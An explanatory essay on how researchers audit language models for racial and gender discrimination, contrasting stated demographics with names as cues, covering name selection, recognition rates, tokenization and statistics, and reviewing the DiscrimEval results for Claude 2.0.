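# Measuring discrimination by language models when demographics are stated and when they are signaled by names, dialect or context

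## How audit studies test for discrimination

Employers have begun to use language models to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. A model discriminates if it treats people differently because of their race, gender, age or another legally protected characteristic. Researchers test for this with a method that social scientists developed to study human employers. They submit applications that are identical except for the detail that indicates the applicant's group, and compare the responses.

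That sign can take two forms. Suppose an accountant applies to a large firm. One version of the application describes her as "a 30-year-old Black woman", so her race and gender are stated attributes. The other gives her age and a name such as Lakisha Washington. The name is a signal, or cue, from which a reader can infer her race and gender although the text never mentions them. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 model with questions of this kind in both forms. The model tended to favor applicants who were not white, but this tendency was much weaker when only names signaled race.

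It isn't obvious which result to believe, because a name and an explicit statement of race give the reader different information. A reader can miss what a name implies about race, or guess wrong. Names also convey things that a statement of race doesn't, such as social class. Stating race explicitly makes it conspicuous, which might trigger whatever behavior the developer trained into the model for when race comes up.

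### The correspondence audit

Comparing the hiring rates of real Black and white applicants cannot show whether employers discriminate. Any gap could come from information that employers see in applications but researchers don't have. Researchers early on tried to solve this by sending pairs of trained actors, matched on height, dress and manner, to interview for the same jobs. Critics replied that training could not make two people identical. The actors also knew the purpose of the study and could unintentionally behave in ways that produced the result they expected.

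A correspondence audit replaces the actors with fictitious applications, so researchers can send the same résumé under names associated with different groups. British researchers were already using this method around 1970. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002.

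Bertrand and Mullainathan started with real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and swapped schools and employers so that Boston résumés could be used in Chicago and vice versa. They sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker groups, then widened the difference by adding items such as an honor or a certificate to the stronger ones. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to choose first names far more frequent in one racial group than in the other. To check these choices, they asked thirty people per name, in public places around Chicago, what race they would assume the person to be. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not identify them as Black names, although both are distinctively Black in the birth records. The share of people who infer the intended group is called the recognition rate, and any experiment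 that signals demographics instead of stating them depends on it.

For each ad, the researchers normally chose four suitable résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé and a White-sounding name to the other. They then waited for employers to phone or write.

Assigning the names at random makes the comparison causal. Let Y(W) be an employer's response to a résumé with a White-sounding name and Y(B) the response to the same résumé with a Black-sounding name, where 1 is a callback and 0 is no response. The effect of the name on that decision is Y(W) − Y(B), which nobody can observe because the employer receives the résumé under only one name. But since the names were assigned at random, the résumés in the two groups are equally good on average and went to the same employers in the same weeks. The difference between the two callback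 rates therefore estimates the average of Y(W) − Y(B), and only the names or chance can have produced that difference.

Of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names, 9.65% received a callback, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names, a callback gap of 3.20 percentage points. If callbacks are treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, though it could plausibly explain a gap of this size in a sample of a few hundred applications. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so having a White-sounding name raised it about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding names.

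The gap in callbacks shows that at least some employers responded to the names, since employers who ignored race would have called both groups back at the same rate. It does not show that those employers were hostile to Black applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan consider another explanation, in which employers aim for a fixed share of Black interviewees and receive so many Black applications that each applicant faces worse odds. Such employers should favor Black applicants for managerial jobs, where fewer of them apply, but the gap there was the same as for other jobs. Bertrand and Mullainathan also note, more carefully than many who cite them, that their effects strictly concern the "racial soundingness of names". An employer may overlook a name, many Black Americans do not have a distinctive one, and the study measured callbacks rather than job offers.

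Four applications per ad provide almost no information about any single employer. In 83% of the Boston and Chicago ads, no applicant heard back. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, therefore picked 108 very large firms and applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. They planned to send eight applications for each job in four pairs, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in every pair. In total, they sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

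Measured in percentage points, that gap is two thirds of the gap from twenty years earlier. The relative gap is far smaller, 9% instead of 50%, because these firms responded to nearly three times as large a share of applications. Anyone comparing audits has to check whether each one reports the gap in percentage points or in relative terms.

Kline and colleagues found that the worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They could name 23 firms as discriminating while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5%. Men and women did equally well on average, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms, because some firms favored men and others favored women. An average gap of zero can therefore hide discrimination in both directions, whether across 108 firms or across the many kinds of decision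 one model makes.

### From employers to models

Audits of human employers use names to signal race because the employer must not suspect a test. American applicants do not normally state their race on a résumé, so an employer would react to the unusual disclosure as well as to the race. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered listing membership in a minority organization but decided against it because an affiliation may convey even more than a name does. To avoid suspicion, they also varied fonts and layouts and never used a name twice for the same ad. Kline and colleagues waited a day or two between pairs of applications.

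Most of these precautions are unnecessary when the decision-maker is a model. A researcher can state the applicant's race in the text. If the model starts each query afresh, it has no memory of the previous application, so the researcher can test the same résumé with every name and every stated group. The researcher can therefore observe both Y(W) and Y(B), which was impossible with an employer, although the model's output has some randomness. The researcher can often also read the model's probability of answering "yes", which is more informative than whether an employer called back.

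Running large numbers of tests also becomes practical. Tamkin and colleagues filled 70 decision questions with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which makes 9,450 prompts for just the version that states demographics. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, took real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for every pairing of four racial groups and two genders. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the paired design of the 108-firm study on fourteen models. Software can also write the résumés. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, recommend this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* to reduce costs, because firms retrain their systems too often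 for hand-built audits to keep up. They acknowledge that a model that writes the second version of a résumé may change how qualified the candidate looks as well as the candidate's group.

Researchers can now check the recognition rate by asking the models instead of surveying people on the street. Gaebler and colleagues asked models for each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. But recognition can vary widely between groups. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave models résumés with several cues at once. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants in at least 98.5% of answers, Native American applicants in 48% and White applicants in 8%. For the last two groups, they mostly answered that they could not tell. A test meant to compare Black and White applicants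 may therefore compare a Black applicant with one whose race the model does not identify.

Audits of language models are usually less realistic than audits of employers. The employers in Boston and Chicago had jobs to fill, whereas a model in an experiment usually answers a hypothetical question. Tamkin and colleagues themselves call the study of real applications the gold standard. And if a model can recognize a test, researchers still have some need to disguise it.

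### Two quantities

Once researchers are free to state race outright, they have to decide what they want to measure. It could be the response to knowing a person's group. It could also be the response to everything a signal brings with it, which includes the group, if the reader notices it, and whatever else the signal suggests. As rough bookkeeping:

response to a name ≈ recognition rate × response to the group + response to the rest of what the name conveys

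If stating an applicant's race changes the approval rate by 5 points, and a model infers race from names in 80% of cases, then using names instead should produce a gap of 4 points. This assumes that the names convey nothing else and that the model treats applicants alike when it doesn't infer their race. A gap of 1 point, or a gap in the opposite direction, would need another explanation. For example, the model might infer other things from the names, or it might react in a particular way to explicit mentions of race. The 4-point estimate is rough because a model may respond differently when a name only suggests that an applicant is Black than when the prompt states it.

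Demographic signals often appear together. Keita and colleagues varied names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases together, and found that five models consistently estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. They then gave the male and female versions the same descriptions. Where the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap. The rest was associated with wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

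Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, formally distinguishes two causal effects of race, either of which can be estimated from one randomized experiment. Suppose a prosecutor reads an arrest file that gives the place of arrest, the prior record, and either the arrestee's race or a name. The all-else-equal effect is the average difference in the prosecutor's decisions between Black and white arrestees when the other facts are the same, such as when both were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The within-race effect lets the other facts vary as they usually do within each group, so it might compare a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white one on the Upper East Side. In Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on election candidates, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when measured by the all-else-equal effect, but a clear one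 when measured by the within-race effect.

When a name signals race, the researcher can only partly choose which of these effects to measure, because the reader's other impressions may change along with the perceived race. Stating the race gives more control, but a reader who learns only that an applicant is Black can still imagine a neighborhood or a school that the text leaves out. Researchers can limit this by including those details.

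Under the US Supreme Court's test for sex discrimination in employment, courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Some scholars, including Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, doubt that such an "all else equal" comparison makes sense for race. They argue that race consists partly of social facts about names, schools and neighborhoods, so nobody can change it by itself. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) reply that race can be a cause in the way a broad color can. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though every red object is also some particular shade. On their account, changing race always means changing some lower-level feature, and the researcher has to say which. This matters for experiments on language models because two studies of "race" may have changed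 quite different words.

### Direct use and proxies

A decision-maker uses a protected attribute directly when the attribute itself, stated or inferred, changes the decision. A proxy is another feature that is correlated with group membership and affects the decision in its place. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the example of criminal records. If the police discriminate against Black people, an employer who applies the same rule about records to everyone will still reject Black applicants more often than other equally qualified applicants.

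US law has a term for each problem. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, including when an employer guesses an applicant's race from a name and acts on the guess. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice, such as a strength test for truck drivers, disadvantages one group more than others without sufficient business justification. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing rules against disparate impact, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

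Correspondence audits test for disparate treatment. They hold the criminal record, the work history and the wording fixed across versions, so they cannot show how those features affect real groups of applicants. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a model that deletes every name and pronoun before it reads an application. An audit that swaps names would correctly find no effect, but the rest of the file may still reveal the applicant's group. In their Texas applications, a simple statistical model could predict race and gender quite accurately even after the researchers had removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges.

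The usual alternative is to compare the rates at which a system selects real applicants from each group, as New York City requires of employers that use automated hiring tools. Selection rates capture the effects of proxies but don't separate them from any real differences in qualifications. The comparison can also depend on the cutoff score the employer chooses. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the unaltered Texas applications from 1 to 5, Black and Hispanic applicants received a 5 more often than White applicants, but White applicants more often scored 4 or higher, and the groups scored 3 or higher at nearly the same rate.

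## What a name conveys besides race and gender

Names used to signal race differ in how reliably they do so and in what they suggest about a person's class, age or religion. Language models add another complication because they process common names as single tokens but split rare names into several.

### How researchers choose names

Most name lists start from records that link names to race. US birth records give the mother's race, and sometimes her education, alongside the child's first name. The census publishes the racial makeup of common surnames. Mortgage lenders ask borrowers about their race, so mortgage applications provide the same kind of data for adults' first names. Researchers use these records to calculate what share of the people with a given name belong to each racial group, then keep the names for which that share is above some cutoff.

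Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, took first names from a mortgage-based list and surnames from the census. For White and Asian names they set the cutoff at 90%. For Black names they accepted 80% for first names and only 45% for surnames. Distinctively Black surnames are scarce: of the 1,000 most common surnames in the US, only nine belong mostly to Black people, according to Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*

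Employers respond to what a name suggests to them, which can differ from what records show about the people who have it. In New York, 80% of children named Jamal have Black mothers, but more than 95% of the people Gaddis surveyed took Jamal for a Black name when it came with a Black surname. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped Maurice and Jerome after their Chicago survey because people associated these names with Black people less than records would suggest. Researchers therefore need people's ratings of names as well as records. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, so that other researchers do not have to run their own surveys.

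Gaddis found 89 correspondence audits since 1970 that signaled race through names, and only 17.5% of them tested how people perceived the names. More than a third reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a popular economics book, and a tenth did not explain their choice of names.

### Recognition and the mother's education

Gaddis asked 7,881 Americans, recruited online in 2014 and 2015, to type the race or ethnicity they associated with each of 20 names, or "none". He drew the 200 first names he tested from New York birth records, so he could pick names that were similarly likely to belong to Black children but differed in class. About 92% of children named either DaQuan or Jabari have Black mothers, but 13% of DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57% of Jabaris'.

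| | Black names recognized as Black | White names recognized as White |
|---|---|---|
| No surname | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| Surname typical of the same group | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| Surname typical of the other group | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Mothers' education in lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Mothers' education in middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Mothers' education in highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

Respondents recognized Black names much more often when less educated mothers tended to choose them. Even when the first names were paired with a Black surname, fewer than 65% of respondents identified Bria, Sade or Lyric as Black, while more than 95% identified DaShawn and Tanisha as Black. For White names, the relationship with education was reversed and weaker.

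These differences are large enough to change the result of an audit. If an employer responded only to race, and by 5 points, names recognized 91.8% of the time would produce a gap of about 4.6 points, while names recognized 59.5% of the time would produce a gap of about 3 points. Gaddis suspects that the choice of names had a similar effect when three teams studied how employers value degrees from for-profit colleges. The team that combined generic first names with Black surnames found no racial discrimination, but the studies differed in other ways, so the names are only one possible reason.

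Recognition of a name's intended race also depends on the reader. Black respondents identified 79.6% of the Black names, while Asian respondents identified 67.7%. Language models can do better than either group. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language models that make decisions about people, four models inferred the intended race every time. This result doesn't show what else they inferred from the names.

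### Class, foreignness, age and religion

A researcher who keeps only the names that people most often recognize as Black will end up mostly with names that less educated mothers chose. This selection strengthens both the race signal and the class signal.

Bertrand and Mullainathan, among others, used data on parents' background to argue that employers were mainly responding to race. Crabtree and colleagues object that such data can't show what a reader infers from a name, because Americans often misjudge economic facts. The researchers instead asked people directly what they inferred, in five surveys with 11,530 respondents. Respondents expected people with White and Asian names to have the most education and the highest incomes, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic names. A few Black names ranked above middle class and a few White names below it, but the two sets of names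 barely overlapped.

In the last of the five surveys, respondents also learned the person's education, such as a bachelor's degree from a public university. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, though the difference was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university. A detailed résumé probably also weakens the class signal from a name, but the name can still signal class in an experiment that adds only two lines of background.

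Class is a confound only when the reader infers it from the name directly rather than from race. An employer may think that Lakisha is Black and therefore assume that she is poor. That is a stereotype about Black people, and stating her race would trigger it too. But the employer may also associate the name itself with poverty, as Germans associate Kevin with a lower social class. Such an employer might reject DaQuan and interview Jabari. Comparing Black and White names combines the two reactions. Comparing DaQuan with Jabari doesn't separate them cleanly either, since fewer readers will recognize Jabari as a Black name.

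The class signal also varies by model. *AgentFairBench* asked its four models to rate the social status each name suggested. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while Qwen, a Chinese model, rated none as lower status. No model rated any White name as lower status. Two models with different gaps on the same list of names may therefore differ in the class they infer from the names rather than in how they treat Black applicants.

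Researchers can separate the effect of class from that of gender or race when there are names that suggest no particular class. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of how chatbots treat users in Chile, first compares ten women's and ten men's names of this kind, such as Carla and Rodrigo. It then uses names that suggest high or low status for each gender. This is harder to do for race in the US, because Black and White names overlap little in perceived class.

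Names carry many associations besides class. Elder and Hayes had people rate 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and found that the ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. So two researchers who each pick five Black women's names from a validated list may still choose names that give readers quite different impressions.

A name can also suggest that a person is foreign. An employer who turns down an applicant named Guadalupe Hernandez may be thinking about work permits or fluency in English. *AgentFairBench* does not interpret any of its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because the names also suggest national origin and its name lists cannot separate the two.

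Names suggest age as well. Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal an age. People were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black, so a comparison meant to measure the effect of race can measure the effect of age instead. Matching names by age in birth records doesn't solve this, because the age people associate with a name is often far from the average age of those who have it. Stating the applicant's age next to the name, as Tamkin and colleagues did, at least limits what the reader can assume about age.

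Religion is particularly hard to separate from ethnicity in Europe, where names from North Africa or Turkey usually also suggest that a person is Muslim. American name lists have the same problem. Several of the Black names in the Boston and Chicago study, including Aisha, Rasheed, Hakim and Kareem, are Arabic in origin, so an employer who avoided applicants with these names may have been reacting to their presumed religion.

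### Rare names and word pieces

Black names in audits are also usually rarer than the White names they are compared with. A human reader may find a rare name unfamiliar, while a language model may split it into pieces. Models process text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, in which common words have their own tokens and rarer words are represented by several. A model may represent Emily as one token but Emilee as two, "Emi" and "lee".

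Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, looked up nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register in the vocabularies of twelve model families and versions. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all twelve. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47% of White names were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 18% of Black names. The share was highest for White men's names (65%) and lowest for Black women's names (12%). Rarity and length explain part of the difference, but after adjusting for both, the odds that a Black name was a single token were still 0.42 times those of a White name.

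Splitting a name matters for an audit only if it changes how a model treats that name. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) was the first direct test of this. It studied BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which were already old and are tiny by current standards. The test used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the right answer should not depend on anybody's name. For each name, it measured how often the model chose a wrong answer that contained a particular word. For example, when the question included the name Nichelle, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

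Repeating this for hundreds of words gave each name a profile. An and Rudinger then tested whether they could use the profile to identify which of two groups a name came from. If the model treated the groups alike, guesses based on the profile would be right about half the time. For BERT, they were almost always right for most pairs of groups, whether the groups differed only in race or only in the number of pieces. The pattern was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. The test shows that the models treated the names differently, but not that they treated one group worse.

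Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether newer models treat a name differently when the tokenizer splits it. They built 200 pairs of names from the same racial and gender group, similar in frequency and length, where one name was a single token and the other was split. They placed the names in applications for fellowships, jobs and loans and in medical assessments, and measured how strongly each model's internal state favored adjectives such as "excellent" or "worried". The results differed systematically between whole and split names in all eight groups. But nobody knows how often each name occurred in the models' training text, so the models may be responding to how familiar a name is, with splitting only a sign that the name is less familiar.

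*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, November 2026) reports a test of a search system that scores how well a professional profile matches a query such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" Kong changed only the name in the profile. The system split 44 of the 60 names into pieces, including 16 of the 18 Black names but only 8 of the 18 White ones, so race and splitting are partly confounded in this list, as Kong acknowledges. Splitting may not have done much harm here, however. Swapping a name for one of another race changed the score 1.09 times as much as swapping within a race, and differences in the number of pieces had no significant effect.

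A smaller test in the same study is more worrying for name audits. Kong replaced Emily with invented words such as Zephyrox, and the scores changed slightly more than they did in swaps such as Emily for Lakisha. The test used only five pairs of each kind, so it is weak evidence about the exact sizes of these changes. But a changed score after a name swap doesn't by itself show that the system reacted to race, because it might react to any unusual string in that position.

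Researchers can choose names with equal numbers of tokens, but they have to do it separately for each model's vocabulary. For example, Nancy is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2, "N" and "ancy".

### Why more prompts cannot replace more names

Names within a group differ in many ways, so a model will probably respond differently to each of them, as people do. *Does Jamal Receive a Harsher Sentence Than James* describes an experiment in which participants recommended longer sentences for Black inmates with more stereotypically Black names, even after the researchers accounted for the inmates' charges and criminal records.

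This limits how precisely an experiment can measure a group difference. Suppose that the effects of individual names within a group have standard deviation s, and that a model's answers for the same name vary from prompt to prompt with standard deviation σ. The researcher uses k names per group and m prompts per name. An average over k names has a variance of s²/k from the names and σ²/(km) from the prompts. The difference between two groups has twice that variance, so its standard error is

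√(2s²/k + 2σ²/(km))

Running more prompts increases m, which shrinks only the second term. However many prompts the researcher runs, the error never falls below

s × √(2/k)

Suppose s is 0.10, meaning that approval rates for individual names typically differ from their group's average by 10 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is then at least 0.08 with 3 names per group, 0.06 with 5 and 0.02 with 50. An experiment with 3 names per group could easily find a 10-point gap between groups that the model treats alike on average, and running a million prompts would make that false result look more certain. The researcher would need 32 names per group for a true gap of 5 points to be two standard errors from zero. Gaddis's list has slightly too few if the names must also be easy to recognize, since only 30 of his 80 Black first names had a recognition rate above 90% when paired with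 a Black surname.

The formula assumes that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about Black and White names in general and has picked a random sample of them. The rare researcher who only wants to know how a model treats Emily and Lakisha can ignore s.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows that the statistical significance of a result can depend on whether the unit of analysis is the model call or the name. Language models decided how much to invest in a startup whose founder had one of 36 names, three per gender from each of six origins. Each run consisted of 5,400 calls to a model. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names more money than those with White American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. A year later the difference was zero. The p-value for this change was below 0.001 when Facchini treated every call as an independent observation, but 0.13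 when the names were the unit, since six French names could have shifted together by chance. Both p-values are corrected for multiple tests. ChatGPT generated the names, and Facchini did not check how people or models perceive them.

Kong similarly warns that the 55,440 name swaps in the search study are not 55,440 independent samples, because they reuse 60 names. A mixed-effects regression can account for this by estimating a group's average effect while letting each name have its own effect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used this method on 40,726 requests to five models, with names from Elder and Hayes's ratings. The regression gives a margin of error that reflects the variation between names, but it can't make up for having too few of them. With five names for each combination of race and gender, or ten per race, the error from names alone would be about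 0.045 if s were 0.10. Vohra and Ravikiran list the small number of names as a limitation, along with class associations that they could not separate from race.

### Names as demographic labels

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, argue that researchers should not use names to label people's race or gender at all, an objection that more and better names would not resolve. Only the people themselves can state their identity, so a researcher who hasn't asked them cannot know how often the labels are wrong. Error rates from one setting also don't carry over to another. For example, Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany.

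The errors also do the most harm to people whom fairness research is supposed to help. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that compared software's guesses with the self-descriptions of nearly 20,000 academic authors. The software mislabeled people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55% to 75% of the time, but white, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time. Labels based on names also misgender many transgender people and exclude people who are neither men nor women.

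Experiments with fictitious applicants mislabel no real person, and Gautam and colleagues call them "marginally acceptable". They still object that such experiments reinforce the belief that names correspond neatly to identities. They do not object to studying which traits a model associates with a name, or how people perceive the name.

One defense of using names is that real decision-makers see them. An employer who assumes that Lakisha is Black will treat her as Black, however she identifies, and a model that screens her résumé may do the same. Names also reach models outside formal applications. Nayeem and Rafiei point out that they appear in email signatures and user profiles and are among the details chatbots most often store about their users. Studies of this kind of treatment should therefore measure the effect of perceived identity, and a name is the realistic way to convey it.

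This reply works for claims about names, which Gautam and colleagues mostly accept. It doesn't cover Black applicants without a distinctive name, who are the majority. In the New York birth records that Gaddis used, only 18.9% of Black children had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Most of the others had names like Anthony, Ashley and Joshua. An audit that compares Lakisha with Emily provides no direct evidence about how a model would treat Black applicants with these names if something other than their name indicated their race.

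## Seventy decisions with race and gender stated or left to a name

Most experiments on language models either state a person's race or signal it, but not both, so comparing the two approaches also means comparing different decisions and different models. Tamkin and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the same 70 decisions to one model, Claude 2.0, in both forms. That model dates from 2023 and Anthropic has since replaced it, so the results may not describe current models. Researchers still use the questions, under the name DiscrimEval. Some have run them on newer models, and some have found faults in them.

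### Writing the questions

Tamkin and colleagues gave a language model a few examples of decisions about a person, such as whether to grant bail, and asked for more until they had 96 topics. For each topic, the model then wrote a paragraph that had blanks for age, race and gender and ended in a yes-or-no question. The researchers read all 96 paragraphs and kept 70. They rejected those about children or students, for example, because filling in the blanks could have produced a "90-year-old child".

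The decisions range from kidney transplants, parole and mortgages to refunds, backstage passes and whether to go on a date. Eighteen concern business and 17 concern government and law. For every decision, "yes" should be the better outcome for the person. The researchers also asked for cases that lean toward "yes" but include some reasons for "no". An accountant applying to a large firm, for instance, has glowing references but would need extensive training.

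In the stated version, the model filled the blanks with each of 135 combinations of age, race and gender, and tidied the grammar. Doing this for all 70 questions produced the 9,450 prompts. In the named version, it replaced the blanks for race and gender with a name and matching pronouns. The 30-year-old Black male accountant might become Jalen Washington, aged 30, and be referred to as "he" in the rest of the paragraph.

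The named version still states the person's age as a number, and its pronouns largely reveal gender. Only race is conveyed entirely by the name, so it is the only attribute for which the experiment really compares an explicit statement with a signal.

A language model also suggested the first names, ten for each combination of race and gender. The researchers took the 25 most common surnames in each group from census data. For Native Americans, they used a baby-name website instead, because that group's most common surnames overlap heavily with those of other groups. They then combined first names and surnames at random.

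Paid raters checked a sample of the finished questions and rated their quality 4.76 out of 5 on average. They agreed even more strongly that "yes" was the better outcome. But the sample covered only 29 of the 70 decisions, and "yes" later turned out to be the worse outcome in two of the unchecked ones.

### From an answer to a score

The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, stopped just before the word "yes" or "no", and read the probability that the model gave to each word. The two probabilities added up to more than 99% on average, so the model would almost never have continued in another way. Reading probabilities reveals small preferences that answers can hide, because a model that answers "yes" for everybody may still give "yes" a higher probability for some people than for others.

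The first step in the scoring removes the small remainder that goes to other words:

p_norm = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The next step converts this normalized probability into log-odds:

y = ln(p_norm / (1 − p_norm)) = ln p(yes) − ln p(no)

The two expressions are equal because 1 − p_norm is p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no)) and the sum in the denominators cancels. Log-odds of zero mean that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and positive values mean that "yes" is more likely.

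The discrimination score is a difference between two groups in these log-odds. A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7, but what that does to the probability depends on where it starts:

| Probability of "yes" for the reference person | Log-odds | Log-odds after adding 1.0 | New probability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | −1.94 | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
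| 95% | 2.94 | 3.94 | 98.1% | 3.1 |

Tamkin and colleagues used log-odds, which have no upper limit, instead of simply comparing probabilities. Someone with a 95% chance of a "yes" can gain at most 5 percentage points, however strongly the model favors them. The paragraphs are designed to lean toward "yes," so many answers may be near 100%, and an average in percentage points would understate the preference.

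One drawback of the score is that it doesn't measure how many people would get a different decision. Going from 98% to 99.3% also counts as +1.0, though it would rarely change the outcome. Suppose a company always follows the model's more likely answer. A preference of +0.5 would then turn a "no" into a "yes" only for applicants whose chance of a "yes" would otherwise have been between 38% and 50%. Few applicants may fall in that range if the model's probabilities are close to 0% or 100% for nearly everyone.

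*The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs* (2024) summarized answers to the questions that state demographics differently, using the difference between the highest and lowest probability of "yes" among the 135 profiles. That difference is never negative, and random variation alone makes it large. If a model had no preferences but its answers varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the highest and lowest of 135 would still be about 5 points apart. The paper also notes that the probabilities of the first word may misstate how certain the model is, a problem that also applies to the discrimination score.

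### The regression

Each of the 9,450 stated prompts yields one log-odds value. Tamkin and colleagues summarize them with a mixed-effects regression:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here y is the list of log-odds values. X records the age, race and gender in each prompt, and β contains the average effect of each (the fixed effects). Z records which of the 70 questions each prompt contains, alone and in combination with the demographics. The random effects in u are how much individual questions differ from the average, and ε is the remaining variation.

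The equation is easier to follow for a single prompt. For question q, it becomes

y = (β₀ + u₀,q) + (β_race + u_race,q) + (β_gender + u_gender,q) + (β_age + u_age,q) × z + ε

where z is the person's age minus 60, divided by the standard deviation of the ages, which is about 26 years. The reference person is a white man of 60. For him the race and gender terms are zero by definition and so is z, which leaves β₀ as his average log-odds. The value of β_race for Black people is then their discrimination score, the average change in log-odds when the text describes a Black person instead of a white one.

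Suppose there were only two questions. On a loan, the reference person has log-odds of 1.0 and an otherwise identical Black applicant has 1.6. On a visa, the log-odds are 2.0 and 2.2. The differences are 0.6 and 0.2, so the discrimination score is their average, 0.4, and the random effects are +0.2 for the loan and −0.2 for the visa. A real mixed-effects regression would pull the random effects somewhat toward zero, because it treats part of the variation between questions as noise.

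Because every question appears with every profile, plain averages of such differences work almost as well as the regression. Tamkin and colleagues checked this and got very similar estimates and margins of error. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, used no regression. They fixed the age at 30, subtracted the average log-odds for white people from the average for Black people in each question, and averaged the differences over the questions.

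White and male are the reference categories because those groups have historically been privileged. The reference age is 60 only because that is the average of the nine ages. The regression fits one straight line from 20 to 100 that crosses zero at 60, so a negative effect for people "over 60" doesn't imply that the model starts treating them worse at that age.

The regression also adds the effects of race and gender, so it can't detect a model that treats Black women differently from what that sum predicts. It lets effects vary by question but not by name, so its margins of error for the named version are too small. With 30 first names per racial group, differences between names add a standard error to the gap between two groups of about a quarter of the names' standard deviation within a group.

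### What Claude 2.0 did

When the text stated race and gender, Claude 2.0 favored women and non-binary people over men, and each of the four other racial groups over white people. It disfavored older people. These patterns held for most decisions. The score for Black people was almost always positive, and that for age was almost always negative or close to zero.

The researchers also had a model rewrite the questions in six styles, including in the first person, as a formal list of facts, with spelling mistakes, and in the voice of someone very anxious to decide correctly. One rewrite added hints of prejudice, such as a wish for a "clean-cut, all-American type". The preferences kept the same direction in all six styles, but the anxious version made them larger and the formal list made them smaller.

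The preferences by race were much smaller when only a name signaled race. They were still positive and statistically significant for Asian, Hispanic and Native American names, but not for Black names. The preference for non-binary people shrank too. Tamkin and colleagues do not report such a drop for women, which makes sense if "she" conveys gender nearly as well as the word "female" does. Both versions stated age as a number, and older people did worse in both.

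The effect of Black names on Claude 2.0's decisions was not statistically significant, but it could still be small and positive, like the others, and slightly too uncertain to pass the test. Concluding that the model treated Black names differently from Asian ones would require a test of the difference between the two. It is safer to conclude that, for every racial group, names produced a weaker preference than explicit statements of race.

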